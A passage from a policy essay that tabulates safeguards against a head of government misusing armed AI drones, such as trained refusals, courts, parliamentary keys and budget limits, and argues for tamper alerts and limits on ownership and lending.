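| Safeguard | Who can remove it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who oversee AI projects | The minister, by not hiring | At once | Auditors, perhaps a year later |
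| An internal directive | The minister | A day | The press, if someone leaks it |
| A supplier's contract terms | The government, by changing supplier | Days to months | The public, if the supplier protests |
| A refusal trained into a model | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | Days to months | Only people who test the model |
| Officers who might refuse | Whoever controls appointments | Days for one, years for a whole corps | Everyone for a general, few for a captain |
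| A court order | A higher court, or a leader who defies it | Hours | Everyone |
| A statute | The legislature, or a leader who waives or ignores it | Months to repeal, a day to waive | Nearly everyone |
| A second key held by parliament | Parliament, or a leader who takes the key by force | Months by law, a night by force | Everyone, within minutes |
| Not owning the machines | Whoever controls the budget | Months to years | Anyone who reads the budget |

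A court order is among the quickest of these limits to remove, but it ranks above a directive because its removal is public. That matters during the crisis itself, because officers tend to wait until they know what others are doing. A prime minister who has to send armed men to take the speaker's key shows every captain in the capital that a limit is being removed by force. The captains would get no such warning if a technician could remove the key requirement in a routine software update.

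A refusal trained into a drone is a much stronger safeguard when the government cannot change it quietly. The law could require the drone fleet to send an automatic alert to parliament and the supreme court whenever anyone alters its software, its list of screened orders or its register of commanders. The prime minister might still make the change, but she would have to do it either weeks early, while parliament could still ask why, or on the night she used the drones, when the alert would be evidence against her.

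The safeguard in the last row is the simplest and probably the most robust in a short crisis, because a leader who can rewrite a directive in an afternoon still cannot buy, arm and crew a fleet of drones overnight. However, she may be able to borrow one. If the army owns armed drones, an emergency declaration may be all she needs to deploy them for policing, so any limit on what the police may own should also restrict what the army may lend them.
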